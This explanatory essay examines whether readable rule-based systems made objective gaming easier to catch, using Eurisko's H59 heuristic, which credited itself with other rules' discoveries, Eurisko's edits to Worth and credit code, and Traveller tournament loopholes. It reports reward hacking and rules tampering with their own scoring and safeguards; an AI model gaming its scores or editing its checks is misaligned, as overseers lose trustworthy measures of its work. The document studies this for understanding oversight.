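# Did readable rules make objective gaming easier to detect and fix? The record of Eurisko and the expert systems

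## Rule-based systems and what it means to game an objective

A rule-based system is a computer program that holds its knowledge as if-then statements that a person can read and edit. Researchers and companies built many of them between the 1970s and the 1990s, for work such as diagnosing infections, identifying molecules and configuring computers to customers' orders. They belong to symbolic AI, the branch of artificial intelligence that stores knowledge as explicit statements. A neural network instead stores knowledge as large tables of numbers, which a person can't interpret by reading them.

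Rule-based programs often went wrong, mostly in mundane ways, and their maintainers corrected the faulty rules. A few programs could also write new rules and keep the ones that scored well. In Eurisko, which the computer scientist Douglas Lenat built around 1980, one such rule got credit for successes it had not contributed to. Lenat could read the rule and see how it worked. We can use the record of these early programs to partly answer whether readable rules help people catch and fix such faults in general, and whether they still help as a system grows.

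### Rules, knowledge bases and inference engines

MYCIN, a Stanford program of the 1970s, advised doctors on treating bacterial infections. *The Context of the MYCIN Experiments*, written by the program's builders, describes it as an expert system, meaning a program that solves complex problems at an expert's level, that people can understand, and that takes in new knowledge easily. Its two main parts were the knowledge base, which stored facts and rules about infections, and the inference engine, the code that applied them to a patient. Most of the knowledge took the form "if there is evidence that A and B are true, conclude there is evidence that C is true". Such an instruction is usually called a production rule, after the production systems that Post proposed in 1943 as a general model of computation.

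Three made-up rules about a car are enough to show the machinery:

1. If the headlights are dim, then the battery is weak.
2. If the battery is weak, then the starter motor gets too little current.
3. If the starter motor gets too little current, then the engine will not turn over.

A mechanic types in that the headlights are dim. The inference engine compares this fact with the "if" side of each rule, finds that rule 1 matches, and adds "the battery is weak" to its working store of facts. On the next pass rule 2 matches, and then rule 3. This is forward chaining, and Davis and King, in *The Origin of Rule-Based Systems in AI*, describe the underlying cycle as repeatedly selecting a rule and executing it. MYCIN mostly used backward chaining, which starts from the goal (will the engine turn over?) and looks for a rule that could settle it, then for a rule that could settle that rule's condition,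 and so on until it reaches a fact that no rule can supply. The program then asks the user for that fact.

Either way, the program can print the rules it used as an explanation. Suppose the car starts normally and the headlights are dim because they are muddy. The mechanic reads down the printout, stops at rule 1, and adds the condition "and the lenses are clean" without having to change the inference engine.

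*The Evolution of MYCIN's Rule Form* lists seven requirements that MYCIN's builders set early on, one of which was that errors should be straightforward to correct, ideally without changing the program's code. In the same chapter, the builders recall that the medical experts could easily criticise individual rules and could track down the sources of poor performance "with relative ease". The team later attached to each rule its author's name, references to the medical literature and, where the wording was cryptic, a justification in plain text. This is encouraging, but it is the builders' recollection of working with a few collaborators on a prototype, and they give no count of the faults they found or missed.

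MYCIN's explanation facility also covered only what was in the rules. The part of the program that chose drugs was at first ordinary code, so the facility could not justify a choice of drug as it could a diagnosis. William Clancey later rewrote that part so that the facility could justify drug choices too, though some of it had to remain an algorithm.

Interaction between rules is a bigger worry. Rules in a production system communicate through a shared store of facts instead of calling one another, and as Davis and King point out, any rule can react to anything in that store. Adding one rule can therefore change when a hundred old ones fire, and the text of the old rules will not show it. Rules also contain bookkeeping. *OPS-5 Rules*, a teaching note on a rule language of the period, gives an invented rule in the style of XCON, a program that configured computers. The rule assigns a power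 supply to a cabinet after testing current and space. It also checks which goal is active, deletes that goal and sets up the next one, so a reader who considers only the power supply will miss perhaps half of what the rule does.

Inspectability is the degree to which a person can read a system's contents, trace what it did, and edit it with a known effect. A person can do all of these with three rules about a car, but a maintainer with ten thousand rules might be able to read and trace everything and still have little idea what an edit will do.

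### Errors and gaming

The muddy headlights exposed an ordinary error, a rule that somebody had written too broadly. Objective gaming, by contrast, means raising a measured score in a way that defeats the score's purpose. It requires a score and a search, which is a process that produces variations and keeps those that score well. It does not require any intention to cheat.

Suppose the car program could write its own rules, and we scored each rule by how rarely a mechanic contradicted its conclusions. The search would eventually find "if the car has a battery, then the battery is either weak or not weak". No mechanic would ever contradict that, so the rule would get a perfect score and the search would keep it, even though it doesn't help anyone repair a car.

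An author's mistake has no particular connection to the tests people run afterwards, so a decent set of tests has a fair chance of catching it. A gamed rule has survived because it did well on the measure, so anyone watching the measure sees an improvement. A gamed rule is also harder to fix for good. Once a maintainer fixes the headlight rule, it stays fixed unless a later edit breaks it. If the maintainer deletes the battery tautology, the search keeps running and may later produce "if the car is in the garage, then something is wrong with it", which is almost as unlikely to be contradicted and almost as useless.

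The shared store makes this worse. In what Davis and King call a "pure" production system, the store is the only place to keep information about the program's state. If the builders also keep the scores there, the rules can alter them. Eurisko's self-crediting rule depended on roughly this kind of access.

Like most expert systems, MYCIN did not search for high-scoring rules. People wrote the rules and judged the results. The maintenance histories of these systems are therefore good evidence about repair but only indirect evidence about gaming. If readable rules did not help maintainers with ordinary mistakes, they are unlikely to help with faults that a search keeps regenerating, but evidence that they did help with ordinary mistakes would leave the question about gaming open.

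Modern machine learning always involves both a search (training) and a score (accuracy on the training data). Rudin (2018), in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, recounts a case from Zech and colleagues, whose neural network for reading x-rays was picking up on the word "portable" printed in the image. The word indicates the type of x-ray machine and has no medical content. Rudin argues that this problem would never have gone unnoticed with an interpretable model. That may be right, but Zech and colleagues did notice it in a neural network.

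### Four jobs

Maintaining a rule-based system involves four jobs: noticing a fault, explaining it, repairing it, and preventing similar faults. Readable rules might help a lot with one job and hardly at all with another, so each is worth considering separately.

Noticing means realising that the behaviour is wrong. In the car example, the problem came to light because an engine started. The text of rule 1 didn't help, since the rule looked sensible. Explaining means finding which rules produced the behaviour and why, and here the printout provided nearly all the information needed.

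Adding one condition to rule 1 fixed this fault. This is case-by-case repair, which corrects one observed fault without removing the class of faults it belongs to. If a car comes in next week with a corroded bulb socket, and another the week after with tinted lenses, rule 1 will need a new condition each time. A structural repair changes the design so that the whole class can no longer occur. For instance, the garage could require every conclusion about the battery to be based on a voltmeter reading.

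A structural repair for gaming might put the scores where rules cannot write to them, or change the score so that the only way to raise it is to do the work. Rudin argues for a version of the second repair for published ratings, saying that people can game them mostly because they are badly designed. A better credit score, for example, would be one that people could raise only by becoming more creditworthy. That is a fine aim, but it assumes that the designer can tell a good measure from a bad one before anything has exploited it, which is often the hard part.

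Oversight scales if neither the effort per fault nor the rate of missed faults rises as the system grows. Both conditions matter because a maintenance team can keep its effort per fault steady by missing more of the difficult ones. Effort is much easier to measure than the rate of missed faults, because no one logs the faults they miss.

### Two expectations about readable systems

Rudin is a good representative of those who expect readable systems to be easier to oversee. The paper argues that people should use inherently interpretable models for high-stakes decisions, rather than black boxes with a second model attached to explain them. Rudin writes that it can be "much easier to detect and debate possible bias or unfairness" in an interpretable model. The main example is a model of just three rules that predicts whether a defendant will be arrested again within two years. It predicts arrest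 for men aged 18 to 20, for people aged 21 to 23 with two or three prior offences, and for anyone with more than three. On data from Broward County, Florida, it does about as well as COMPAS, a proprietary score that draws on more than 130 factors. Rudin adds that if clerks mistype one entry in a hundred, more than half of all COMPAS surveys will contain an error.

Rudin's work on predicting failures in New York City's electrical grid also gives the argument some support from practice. The choice of algorithm changed performance by at most 1%. Being able to interpret the results helped far more, because that was how the team found errors in the data and false assumptions about where the data came from.

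But the method that produced the three rules buys its readability by keeping models small. It looks for the model *f* that minimises

$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\mathbf{1}[f \text{ misclassifies case } i] \;+\; \lambda \cdot \text{size}(f)$$

that is, the share of the *n* training cases the model gets wrong, plus a penalty λ for every rule. With λ at 0.01, an extra rule has to remove at least one percentage point of error to earn its place. Always guessing the commoner of two answers gives an error of at most 50% with no rules at all, so at that setting the best list can never exceed fifty rules. Expert systems ran to hundreds or thousands. Rudin does note that a large logical model can still yield a small explanation for each decision, and anyone who wants to extend the argument to large systems has to lean on that.

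Lenat and Marcus (2023), in *Getting from Generative AI to Trustworthy AI*, rely heavily on the traceability of rule-based reasoning. Their example is Lenat's later project Cyc, a knowledge base with tens of millions of hand-written assertions. They write that Cyc gives a complete step-by-step trace for every argument it produces, along with the source of each fact and rule. If asked whether a person who watches their daughter take her first step is smiling, a system of this type can derive a yes from statements such as "people love their children" and "when something makes you happy, you smile", and the derivation also explains the answer.

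Lenat and Marcus concede that such statements are only usually true, and that a long chain of them can go wrong although the logic is sound. The arithmetic is unkind here. They describe Cyc as often producing arguments a hundred steps long. If each step held 99% of the time, independently of the others, all hundred would hold only about 37% of the time, and a person checking them one by one would find nothing to object to. (Cyc does weigh arguments for and against an answer, which should help.)

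Readable traces can miss a problem. Lenat reports in a footnote that Cyc's general theorem prover, the slowest of its reasoning components, had timed out on more than a million consecutive queries over decades before the team noticed and switched it off. A trace shows the steps that led to an answer, so it leaves out a component that never contributes to one.

The opposing view is that only small systems are readable in this way. *The Mythos of Model Interpretability* (2016) questioned the common claim that linear models are interpretable and deep neural networks are not. John Wentworth went further in *Deep Learning Systems Are Not Less Interpretable Than Logic/Probability/Etc* (2022). A diagram in which "season" influences "rain" and "sprinkler", and both of those influence "wet sidewalk", looks transparent, but the mathematics does not use the labels. If they were replaced with random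 strings, the model would behave identically, but a reader could no longer understand it. Calling a node "tree" also does not establish that it tracks trees. Wentworth considers the labels a hazard because they make people feel they have understood something they have not checked.

The pseudonymous writer 1a3orn argues in *Giant (In)scrutable Matrices* (2023) that models are hard to interpret because of their subject matter. 1a3orn predicts that any model that matched GPT-4 at predicting human text, whatever it was made of, would be very hard to interpret at first because it would have to represent an enormous part of the world. The claim is about learned models and applies to hand-built rules only by extension. Cole Wyeth's *Glass box learners want to be black box* (2025) is more relevant to programs that rewrite themselves. Wyeth thinks that a fairly short, elegant algorithm for intelligence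 is possible, but that it would learn and modify itself until it looked like noise. Wyeth also doubts that an algorithm's simplicity makes it easier to tell what it is optimising, which an overseer worried about gaming needs to know. Wyeth calls the essay "intuitive speculation with scattered mathematical justification", so it should be given limited weight. A reader's comment on the essay extends the argument to hand-written systems, saying that source code that directly encoded facts such as the usual colour of tires would become inscrutable too, because the world is complicated.

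The two sides disagree less than their titles suggest. Hardly anyone would dispute that three rules are easier to oversee than a neural network. A commenter on Wentworth's post points out that an approach needing 5 unlabelled parameters is obviously more interpretable than deep learning needing 5,000, but that neither is interpretable at a trillion against a quadrillion. The two sides disagree about systems that have grown large while each line remains legible, and neither side has much data on these. Rudin's models are tiny, Lenat and Marcus describe what Cyc offers without measuring how many faults its traces helped anyone find, and Wentworth, 1a3orn and Wyeth argue from principle.

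As rules accumulate, the effort each repair takes and the share of faults that go undetected should stay roughly level if the optimists are right and rise if the sceptics are. Any rise would probably appear first in noticing and preventing faults, where a trace helps least. The evidence comes from a case report on Eurisko, a public wargaming contest, maintenance records from XCON, tests of how well people and checking programs find faults in rules, the history of entering knowledge into Cyc, correction logs spanning years, and the behaviour of other systems that write readable rules or code.

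## Eurisko's self-crediting heuristic and how Lenat repaired it

Eurisko was a program for making discoveries. Lenat gave it starting concepts in a field, such as number theory, chip design or a space-combat wargame, and a set of heuristics, which are rules of thumb for proposing, changing and judging concepts. The program then ran for hundreds of hours, looking for new concepts and, by the same methods, new heuristics. One of the first heuristics it produced, H59, reached nearly the highest possible score by crediting itself with other rules' discoveries. Almost everything we know about H59 comes from a single paragraph in Lenat's 1983 paper *EURISKO*.

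### Units, slots and Worth

Eurisko stored each concept in a unit, a record of named fields called slots. The unit for the energy gun, a weapon in the wargame, was about half a page long. Some of its slots listed the classes the gun belonged to, and others pointed to related units, such as one holding the gun's chances of hitting. A slot called MyCreator recorded who had made the unit. For the energy gun this was Lenat, who typed it in on 4 June 1981. When a heuristic made a unit, the slot held the heuristic's name.

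Two more slots held scores between 0 and 1000. Worth was an estimate of how useful energy guns are on ships, and MyWorth was an estimate of how useful the unit had been to Eurisko's own research. Both started at 500. In simulated battles, fleets could buy enough armour to make energy guns harmless, so those that relied on the guns kept losing, and the guns' Worth gradually fell to 100. MyWorth fell to 400 after Eurisko spent some time looking for analogies between energy guns and other weapons without success.

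Credit assignment means deciding how much credit or blame each part of a system deserves for a result. It can go wrong without any gaming. Eurisko derived a heuristic from the poor record of energy guns: if a weapon can't hit at all at one range, it is probably not worth having many of them. Lenat considered this good advice reached by mistake, since the guns' main problem was armour. Someone reading the rules to check them would have had no reason to object.

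Heuristics were also units, each with its own Worth. The heuristic H1 appears in the logs of several runs that Lenat (1981) saved at Stanford. Its rule was to make narrower versions of any action that occasionally did something valuable but mostly produced rubbish. A quick test, in a slot called IfPotentiallyRelevant, checked whether the action had any recorded uses. A slower test, in IfTrulyRelevant, checked that some, but fewer than a fifth, of the action's results had high Worth. If the action passed both tests, H1's Then slots printed a message, recorded a conjecture and added a task to the agenda, the list of rated jobs from which Eurisko chose what to do next.

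Lenat adopted these small slots after his experience with AM, his program of the mid-1970s. AM explored elementary mathematics by altering short pieces of code in Lisp, the programming language it was written in. Its definition of a set of sets, for instance, was a two-line test that something is a set and that all its members are sets. Replacing "set" with "list" throughout gives a list of lists, which is also reasonable to study. Lenat later decided that AM had worked mainly because Lisp suits mathematics so well that small changes to short programs often produce other meaningful concepts. In hindsight, he described this as a "fluke."

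When Lenat tried the same method on heuristics, many of which had If or Then parts more than a page long, the results were terrible. Over about six years he split those parts into many specialised slots, and the average piece of code shrank from 60 lines to 3. After that, blind changes produced sensible new rules fairly often.

The redesign made Eurisko's rules easier to inspect but also easier for the search to tamper with, because a three-line slot with a known purpose is easy for both people and programs to edit.

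### Rules that edited rules

Lenat saw no need to separate rules about rules from other rules. A heuristic for improving actions could work on number theory, on Lisp functions or on itself. In the log of 20 March 1981, H1 met its own conditions, and Eurisko began making narrower versions of it. It copied the rule repeatedly and altered one slot in each copy. Few of the changes look like improvements. One copy lost some words from its abbreviated description, another got a different number in its printing instruction, and a third had its Worth cut from 705 to 291.

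In the same log, many tasks on Eurisko's agenda carried a tag naming the heuristic to credit. H1 supplied the tag for the tasks it proposed, using code in its agenda slot that included an instruction to credit H1. This works as long as the code isn't edited, but Eurisko was built to edit it. A blind edit had already redirected credit by producing a copy of H1 with an instruction to credit a different copy, H1-2.

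Eurisko could alter Worth just as easily. H19 was a heuristic for deleting new units that duplicated old ones. In Lenat's log of 29 March 1981, Eurisko copied H19 and raised the copy's Worth from 150 to 814, although the copy had done nothing to earn it. The program flagged the copy as a duplicate to destroy but still scheduled a search for uses of it. That search got a rating of 758, compared with 426 for the same search on earlier copies.

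Both ratings are what you get by averaging the copy's Worth with 702, apparently the Worth of the heuristic that proposed the search:

$$\frac{814+702}{2}=758 \qquad\qquad \frac{150+702}{2}=426$$

The same formula, with 700 in place of 702, fits the ratings of two altered units in the 20 March log. An unearned Worth therefore directly increased a unit's claim on the machine's time.

In these logs, Eurisko printed an English description of each alteration above the resulting code, but the two do not always match. Just above the code that credits H1-2, the English message describes a change from H1 to H1-4, so someone skimming the English would have misunderstood what the new rule did. At least three other alterations in the log of 20 March have similar mismatches, and the log does not explain any of them.

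### H59

H59 quickly reached a Worth of 999. Lenat was excited and examined the rule, but could not at first understand what it was doing so well. He then monitored it carefully as the program ran and finally saw that whenever a new conjecture with high worth appeared, H59 "put its own name down as one of the discoverers".

H59 put its name on successes it had nothing to do with. If credit still worked as it had in March, this was a small step from normal behaviour, since H1 already put its own name on the tasks it proposed.

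An invented example shows why such a rule rises so fast. Suppose that a good conjecture adds 20 to the Worth of every rule listed as its discoverer, that a bad one subtracts 5, and that one conjecture in five is good. An ordinary rule that starts at 500 and makes 100 conjectures gains 20 × 20 = 400 and loses 80 × 5 = 400, so it ends at 500. A self-crediting rule makes no conjectures of its own and adds its name only to other rules' good ones, so it never loses Worth. If it also starts at 500, it reaches 500 + 25 × 20 = 1000, the top of the scale, after 25 good conjectures, which the other rules produce in about 125 attempts.

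Splitting the credit among the listed discoverers would slow the impostor's rise, but it would also lower the score of the rule that made the conjectures. Each good conjecture then adds 10 to that rule and 10 to the impostor. The impostor still reaches the top, after 50 good conjectures instead of 25. The rule that made the conjectures gains 200 over its 100 conjectures and loses 400, so it falls from 500 to 300.

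It would be better to credit only the rule that was running when the conjecture appeared. But Eurisko's rules could have edited the code for that check, and any rule that happened to disable it would have scored better than its rivals. Lenat makes the general point that this type of cheating was particularly difficult to prevent because the rules had full access to Eurisko's code, including any safeguard he might add. He eventually set aside a small "meta-level" of code that the rest of the system could not modify.

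Eurisko's readable rules did not help anyone notice a fault. Lenat looked at H59 because its score was very high, which he took to be good news. Hand-written heuristics in the March logs mostly had a Worth of around 700, so a rule that used the same trick but settled at 700 would have looked like any other decent rule. Nobody knows whether Eurisko contained any such rules.

Readable rules helped more with explaining the gaming, although examining the rule was not enough. Lenat designed Eurisko and wrote its language and most of its early contents, but he still had to watch H59 in action before he understood it. He used a trace of the running program and could connect what he saw there to one particular rule, which is an advantage over a neural network.

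The protected code worked by restricting access, so it did not depend on the rules being readable. An engineer who understands none of a neural network's weights can still keep its score somewhere the network can't write to. Lenat learned what he needed to protect by reading and monitoring H59.

Lenat does not describe what the protected level contained. Locking the code that calculates Worth would not stop H59 if rules still supplied the names of discoverers. The protected code would also have to write those names itself or check them against a record of which rule had run. Even then, a rule could get a high Worth by making conjectures that the program's judging heuristics overrate. Lenat reports no later case of the cheating, but he gives no figures on how long or how carefully he looked.

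The repair also went against the program's design. Lenat had wanted Eurisko to be able to examine and change every part of itself, including its control structure, but he had to put part of it off limits.

### Other faults and who caught them

Straight after H59, Lenat describes another strange rule, which Eurisko produced during what he calls a "daring but ill-advised experiment". It was a heuristic for eliminating all machine-made heuristics, on the grounds that they were terrible. Eurisko could identify these, presumably from the MyCreator slot. Luckily, this heuristic was itself one of the first to be eliminated, which ended the problem. Even perfect legibility would not have helped, because nobody read the rule in time.

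Eurisko handled a different fault almost entirely by itself. H12 had worked well many times, so another heuristic proposed generalising it. H12's quick relevance test required several conditions to hold together, and Eurisko replaced the AND with OR. The new version passed the quick test much more often, but it was truly relevant no more often than the old one, and its test took about as long to run. Eurisko detected the mistake and deleted the new version.

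It then wrote several heuristics, each of which would have prevented the mistake if it had existed earlier:

- never replace AND with OR in an If slot
- never generalise the quick relevance test
- never change the main connective in a slot

These are competing diagnoses of one error, and at least some of them are too broad. Eurisko gave each only a limited chance of being followed and kept records of how they did. The ban on replacing AND with OR became permanent, as did a variant of the ban on generalising the quick test. (A heuristic called HAvoid2AND appears in the log of 29 March. From its name it could be an early form of one of these bans, but the log does not print its contents.)

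The timing checks worked similarly. A quick relevance test is only useful if it is much faster than the slow one, and an individual rule was supposed to take about a minute to run. Eurisko recorded how long each part took. If a new rule's quick test was slower than its slow test, the program could detect and correct this, and Lenat writes that this happened many times with machine-made rules. The same records let Eurisko detect that it might be stuck in an endless loop, even one with no obvious cause in the code.

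In both cases somebody had stated the purpose of a part in a form that the program could measure. Eurisko could compare two running times without understanding either test. The slot that listed a discovery's discoverer also had a purpose, which was to name the rule that really made the discovery, but Lenat describes no measurement that would have tested whether it did.

Work on Lisp itself went less smoothly. Lisp has two common equality tests. EQ checks whether two things are the same object in memory, and EQUAL checks whether they have the same structure and contents. Eurisko found that EQ was a special case of EQUAL and tried running EQ first to save time. To Lenat's surprise, this sped EQUAL up, which exposed a small bug in the Lisp system that its maintainers then fixed.

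Eurisko then replaced EQUAL with EQ in parts of its own code. A few of these changes were improvements, but most were bugs. It also defined the class of objects for which the two tests always agree, which Lisp programmers call atoms. It then began overwriting a field attached to atoms, which destroyed the environment it was running in. Lenat compares the discovery to humankind's discovery of atoms and says it was hard to stop the program from doing it again, but he does not say whether or how he stopped it.

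Eurisko was worst at editing its own control code. Lenat had represented the main loop, which selects a task, carries it out and reviews the result, as units that Eurisko could edit, so that the program could improve the loop. He writes that this "has always resulted in bugs", which he attributes to the program's limited knowledge of programming and learning. Eurisko could edit a three-line slot with a narrow purpose fairly safely, but a change to the loop affected everything else. Lenat did find the editable units useful for explaining what the program was doing and for running the timing checks.

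Lenat also relied largely on rules to handle the user's requests. Eurisko put them on its agenda at a very high priority and dealt with interruptions promptly out of "courtesy (as defined by rules)". Fortunately, the underlying Lisp system had its own way of pausing a program.

The log of 20 March shows someone, presumably Lenat, using it. The run had stalled during a search for examples. He interrupted it, opened two heuristics in the editor, and looked through the functions that were running. The cause was a short piece of ordinary Lisp that checked whether a list contained repeated items. It compared the first item with the rest, dropped the first item and started again, but had no instruction to stop when the list ran out. He added a clause to stop it, made the paused function return "true", and the run continued.

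The function's editing date was 7 March, so its author had probably left the error in two lines of code for nearly two weeks. Any Lisp programmer asked to look for a mistake there would have found it in seconds. Lenat knew where to look because the run had stalled.

The following table sets out who or what did each of the four jobs in these cases.

| Fault | Noticing | Explaining | Repairing | Preventing |
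|---|---|---|---|---|
| H59 credits itself | Lenat, because of its Worth | Lenat, by monitoring the run | Lenat | Protected code |
| Rule against machine-made rules | Nobody in time | Lenat, afterwards | Luck | Not reported |
| AND changed to OR in H12 | Eurisko's records of use | Eurisko, as several guesses | Eurisko | New heuristics |
| Quick tests that were slow | Eurisko's timing records | The same records | Eurisko | None, but the check catches repeats |
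| Damage to Lisp atoms | Not reported; probably crashes | Lenat | Not reported | Hard, by Lenat's account |
| Edits to the control code | Not reported | Lenat, in general terms | Not reported | Not reported |
| List check that never stopped | The user, because the run stalled | The user, in the paused program | The user, with one clause | None |

Nobody found the fault in any of these cases by reading through the rules. But these are the incidents Lenat thought worth publishing, plus one that happens to survive in a log. He had a routine for reading the rules but left no list of what he found with it.

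### The morning inspections

Lenat describes the routine as he used it for the wargame, whose national tournament he won with Eurisko's fleets in 1981 and 1982. Eurisko ran overnight on one or more Xerox workstations, and each morning, after about 12 hours of machine time, Lenat went through the results. He removed heuristics he thought invalid or undesirable and rewarded the ones "he understood and liked". The wargame work took 1,300 hours of machine time, or a little over a hundred inspections at that interval. He credited the win about 60% to himself and 40% to Eurisko.

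The paper's best evidence that readable rules helped is probably that one person could review a night's output and correct it before the next run. Lenat notes that he occasionally caught flaws in the new design rules that would have wasted enormous amounts of time before Eurisko corrected them. If he couldn't have read the rules, he would have found these flaws only after they produced bad results.

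When Lenat inspected Eurisko's rules, he also rewarded the ones he understood and liked, so his approval affected their scores and became part of what the search selected for. This would have held back rules that were useful but obscure, and favoured rules that looked sensible whether or not they were useful. The rule about weapons that can't hit at some range looked sensible and was also good advice.

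It is also unclear from the paper whether this kind of oversight scales. The chip-design work took about ten times as much machine time as the wargame. Inspecting it every 12 hours would have meant about a thousand inspections, and Lenat doesn't say whether he kept to that schedule. More rules would have made each inspection longer, since rules interact. Lenat also doesn't report how many rules he removed or how many bad ones he later found he had missed.

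### How far anyone can check the account

Lenat describes in one sentence what H59 did, but does not give its code or the date or length of the investigation. Readers have to trust his summary, and a dispute about AM shows why some hesitated to.

In 1984 Ritchie and Hanna published a critique of AM as a case study in the methods of AI research. They argued that although AM's results were impressive, the published descriptions left its techniques obscure, which made it a poor foundation for other people's work. Lenat's thesis had presented AM in informal pseudocode, a mixture of English and programming notation. The blog post *Some Documents on Am and Eurisko* attributes some misunderstandings in the later criticism to that choice. That may excuse AM, but it largely supports their complaint about the descriptions, since a heuristic written in English can be easy to follow and still leave out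 what made the program work.

Lenat and John Seely Brown replied in *Why AM and Eurisko Appear to Work* (1984), attributing both programs' success to a close fit between the way they represented concepts and the operations that altered them. This was the argument about Lisp and mathematics again, and it was fairly candid, since it moved much of the credit for AM's discoveries from the readable heuristics to a property of the programming language that no heuristic mentioned. If this is right, people who read AM's heuristics to learn why it succeeded were reading the wrong part. This too was a kind of credit assignment error, and it lasted for years in a system that its builder could read from end to end.

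Kenneth Haase at MIT later reimplemented the approach in a program called Cyrano. Haase stressed that the close fit has to survive each round of new concepts, since each round builds on the vocabulary of the last. A reimplementation is a reasonable test of whether the discovery method works, but it is a poor test of the H59 story, because a self-crediting rule can only arise if rules can write to the credit records, and a tidier program might never allow that.

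The obvious way to check is to read the original code, but for forty years almost nobody could. AM had been available to people at Stanford, and Lenat listed in his thesis the files to take if they wanted to "steal" it. The university's archives hold a printout of AM's code that he made in December 1975. He was much more protective of Eurisko, and when people asked in later decades, he said he had not kept a copy of either program.

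In November 2023 a pseudonymous programmer found AM and Eurisko in SAILDART, a public archive of files from Stanford's old AI laboratory. White_Flame recounts in *Doug Lenat's source code for AM and EURISKO* that the files were password-protected until Lenat's death and turned up in a search for file names from the thesis. Another programmer soon had Eurisko running "with almost no changes" in Medley, a modern revival of the Lisp system Lenat used. Seveno4's *EURISKO* repository now has instructions that let anyone do the same.

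Nobody seems to have reported finding H59 or the protected level in these files. In the log of 29 March 1981, the numbered heuristics stop at H19. Lenat added H61, H62 and H63 for the wargame, and his energy gun unit dates from that June. If he numbered heuristics in order, H59 appeared some time in the spring, and earlier versions of the program won't contain it. H59 may also have had a different name at first. The machine-made copies in the March logs have names like H1-5, so Lenat may have renamed H59 once it became interesting, and a search for "H59" in an earlier file would miss it.

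H59 may also never have been in the source code. Eurisko created its new rules in the memory of a running program, and they survived only if someone saved that memory. Judging by the logs, a good deal seems to have carried over from one session to the next. When the run on 20 March 1981 began, the user chose not to initialise everything, so Eurisko reset only the definitions of the slots. In Lenat's log of 24 March, the user chose to initialise everything. A program that starts with leftovers from earlier sessions can behave differently from a freshly loaded copy with identical code.

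The protected level is a better thing to search for, since Lenat must have written it by hand. Finding it would show whether the repair covered the names of discoverers or only the calculation of Worth. If it can't be found, someone could run the recovered program repeatedly from a clean start and count how often it produces a rule that takes credit for other rules' work. The March logs make such a rule look quite possible, because they show credit instructions in editable code and at least one change to the name in them. The logs support Lenat's account of how a rule could have cheated, but his paper is still the only evidence that H59 did.

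## The Traveller tournaments: loopholes in a public rulebook

The evidence about Eurisko's wargame fleets is better than the evidence about H59, because the fleets fought in public. In the game, Trillion Credit Squadron, players design fleets of spaceships and fight them against each other. Game Designers' Workshop published it for the role-playing game Traveller and ran the tournaments. Lenat won at the Origins convention in 1981 and 1982, largely through loopholes that Eurisko had found.

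Lenat wanted these exploits because he was trying to win the tournament, and he didn't mind that the designs had little to do with real warfare. The organisers had a reason to stop him. Their rules were in plain English, and they could read all of them and change them between tournaments. If readable rules make gaming easy to fix, the organisers should have been able to fix it easily.

### Twenty behemoths or ninety-six rocks

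Each entrant had a trillion credits to spend on a fleet. Lenat estimates that designing a ship involved about 50 choices, with around 10 options for each, and a fleet could contain up to 100 ships. The rules ran to over a hundred pages. Most battles were tactically trivial, so the player with the better design usually won.

The game's designers had studied their own rules with a linear programming model. Linear programming finds the quantities *x*₁ to *x*ₙ (tons of armour, say, or numbers of guns) that maximise

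$$c_1x_1 + c_2x_2 + \dots + c_nx_n$$

within limits on cost, weight and so on that are also simple sums. The designers' answer was a fleet of about 20 enormous ships. Lenat gave Eurisko a similar fleet to start from, and most of the other entrants brought something similar to the tournament. He doesn't explain why the model missed better designs. One likely reason is that a linear model treats each extra gun or crew member as worth the same as the last, whereas some of the loopholes depended on sudden jumps.

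Eurisko altered the starting fleet at random and simulated battles between the variants. Fleets with more, smaller and more heavily armoured ships did better. The final 1981 fleet had 96 ships, 75 of them of one slow, heavily armoured type with many small missile weapons. Each of the 75 was a hollowed-out asteroid, a cheap kind of ship that players called a "rock".

In a typical battle, the enemy's 20 ships sank about 15 of Eurisko's in the first exchange of fire and lost about 5. Eurisko lost more ships but a smaller share of its fleet, 16% against the enemy's 25%. The second exchange left Eurisko with 70 ships and the enemy with 11, and two more left them with 46 and 1. Pete, in *Eurisko and TCS*, a discussion among Traveller players, considers this core of the fleet fair. That seems right, because the designers had simply misjudged which fleets were strong.

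### Three loopholes

The crew-loss rule was a clearer mistake. A hit on the crew cut it to the largest power of ten below its current size, so 370 people became 100 and 82 became 10. One hit would therefore cut a crew of 99 to 10, but a crew of 101 only to 100. Eurisko designed ships that needed 99 people and gave them 101, so they still had enough crew after the first hit, though a second would leave only 10. Anyone who tries the rule on 99 and 101 can see the problem, but the game's designers presumably had no reason to try those numbers.

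The loophole that decided the 1981 final involved at least three rules. Players rolled dice to hit a ship and adjusted the result for factors such as its size and agility. If a ship was small and agile enough, these adjustments meant that no roll with an ordinary weapon could hit it. Players could also hold ships in reserve behind a line of battle and repair damaged ships during the battle.

Eurisko found the unhittable ship by accident. In one simulation, a lifeboat was the only survivor of an otherwise awful fleet, and the winning side could not destroy it. Combined with the other two rules, the lifeboat made it almost impossible to lose. A player who was behind could leave it in front, withdraw everything else for repairs, and then effectively restart the battle. When Lenat explained this to his opponent in the final, the opponent did a few calculations and surrendered without fighting.

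Someone reading the rules one at a time would have found little to object to, because it is reasonable for small, fast ships to be hard to hit, for fleets to have reserves, and for crews to repair their ships.

Eurisko also searched for a ship that could destroy lifeboats, and eventually found one with no armour, very slow engines and a single enormous accelerator weapon that was easy to aim. The design was useless in ordinary combat. Lenat included it in case another entrant had a lifeboat, but nobody did.

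The third loophole let ships use weapons as armour. *HG Starships* records a 1995 mailing-list discussion in which Munn, Clark and colleagues puzzled over the fleet's many weak weapons. One of them pointed out that the defender chose which system in a category to lose, so a cheap laser could take a hit that would otherwise have damaged something useful. Lenat confirms that most of his ships carried a laser for this purpose.

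### Repairing the rulebook

Lenat writes that the organisers changed the rules after the 1981 tournament, nullifying most of the fleet's unusual features. They banned repairs during battle, for example, which made the lifeboat almost worthless.

A draft of the changes, dated 4 February 1982, survives among Lenat's old files at Stanford. *Trillion Credit Squadron Tournament Rules Modifications* (Housman, 1982) sets out 15 numbered groups of proposals, with comments from two reviewers identified only as BE and THS. Doug Housman was planning to run some of the 1982 play. The draft shows how well people who knew the game understood its faults, though not which changes the organisers finally adopted.

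| Fault | Housman's proposal | Possible difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Some ships are impossible to hit | A roll of 12 always hits a fighter | A large lifeboat might not count as a fighter |
| Ships repair themselves too quickly | No repairs in tournaments | None noted |
| Weak weapons soak up damage | One hit destroys a whole turret battery | Ships under 500 tons are exempt |
| Missiles never run out, and some games pass 400 turns | Limited ammunition, such as 30 turns for a missile bay | More bookkeeping |
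| Ships rely on fuel tanks that they can drop | Players must provide tugs for the tanks | THS remembered a different speed requirement |

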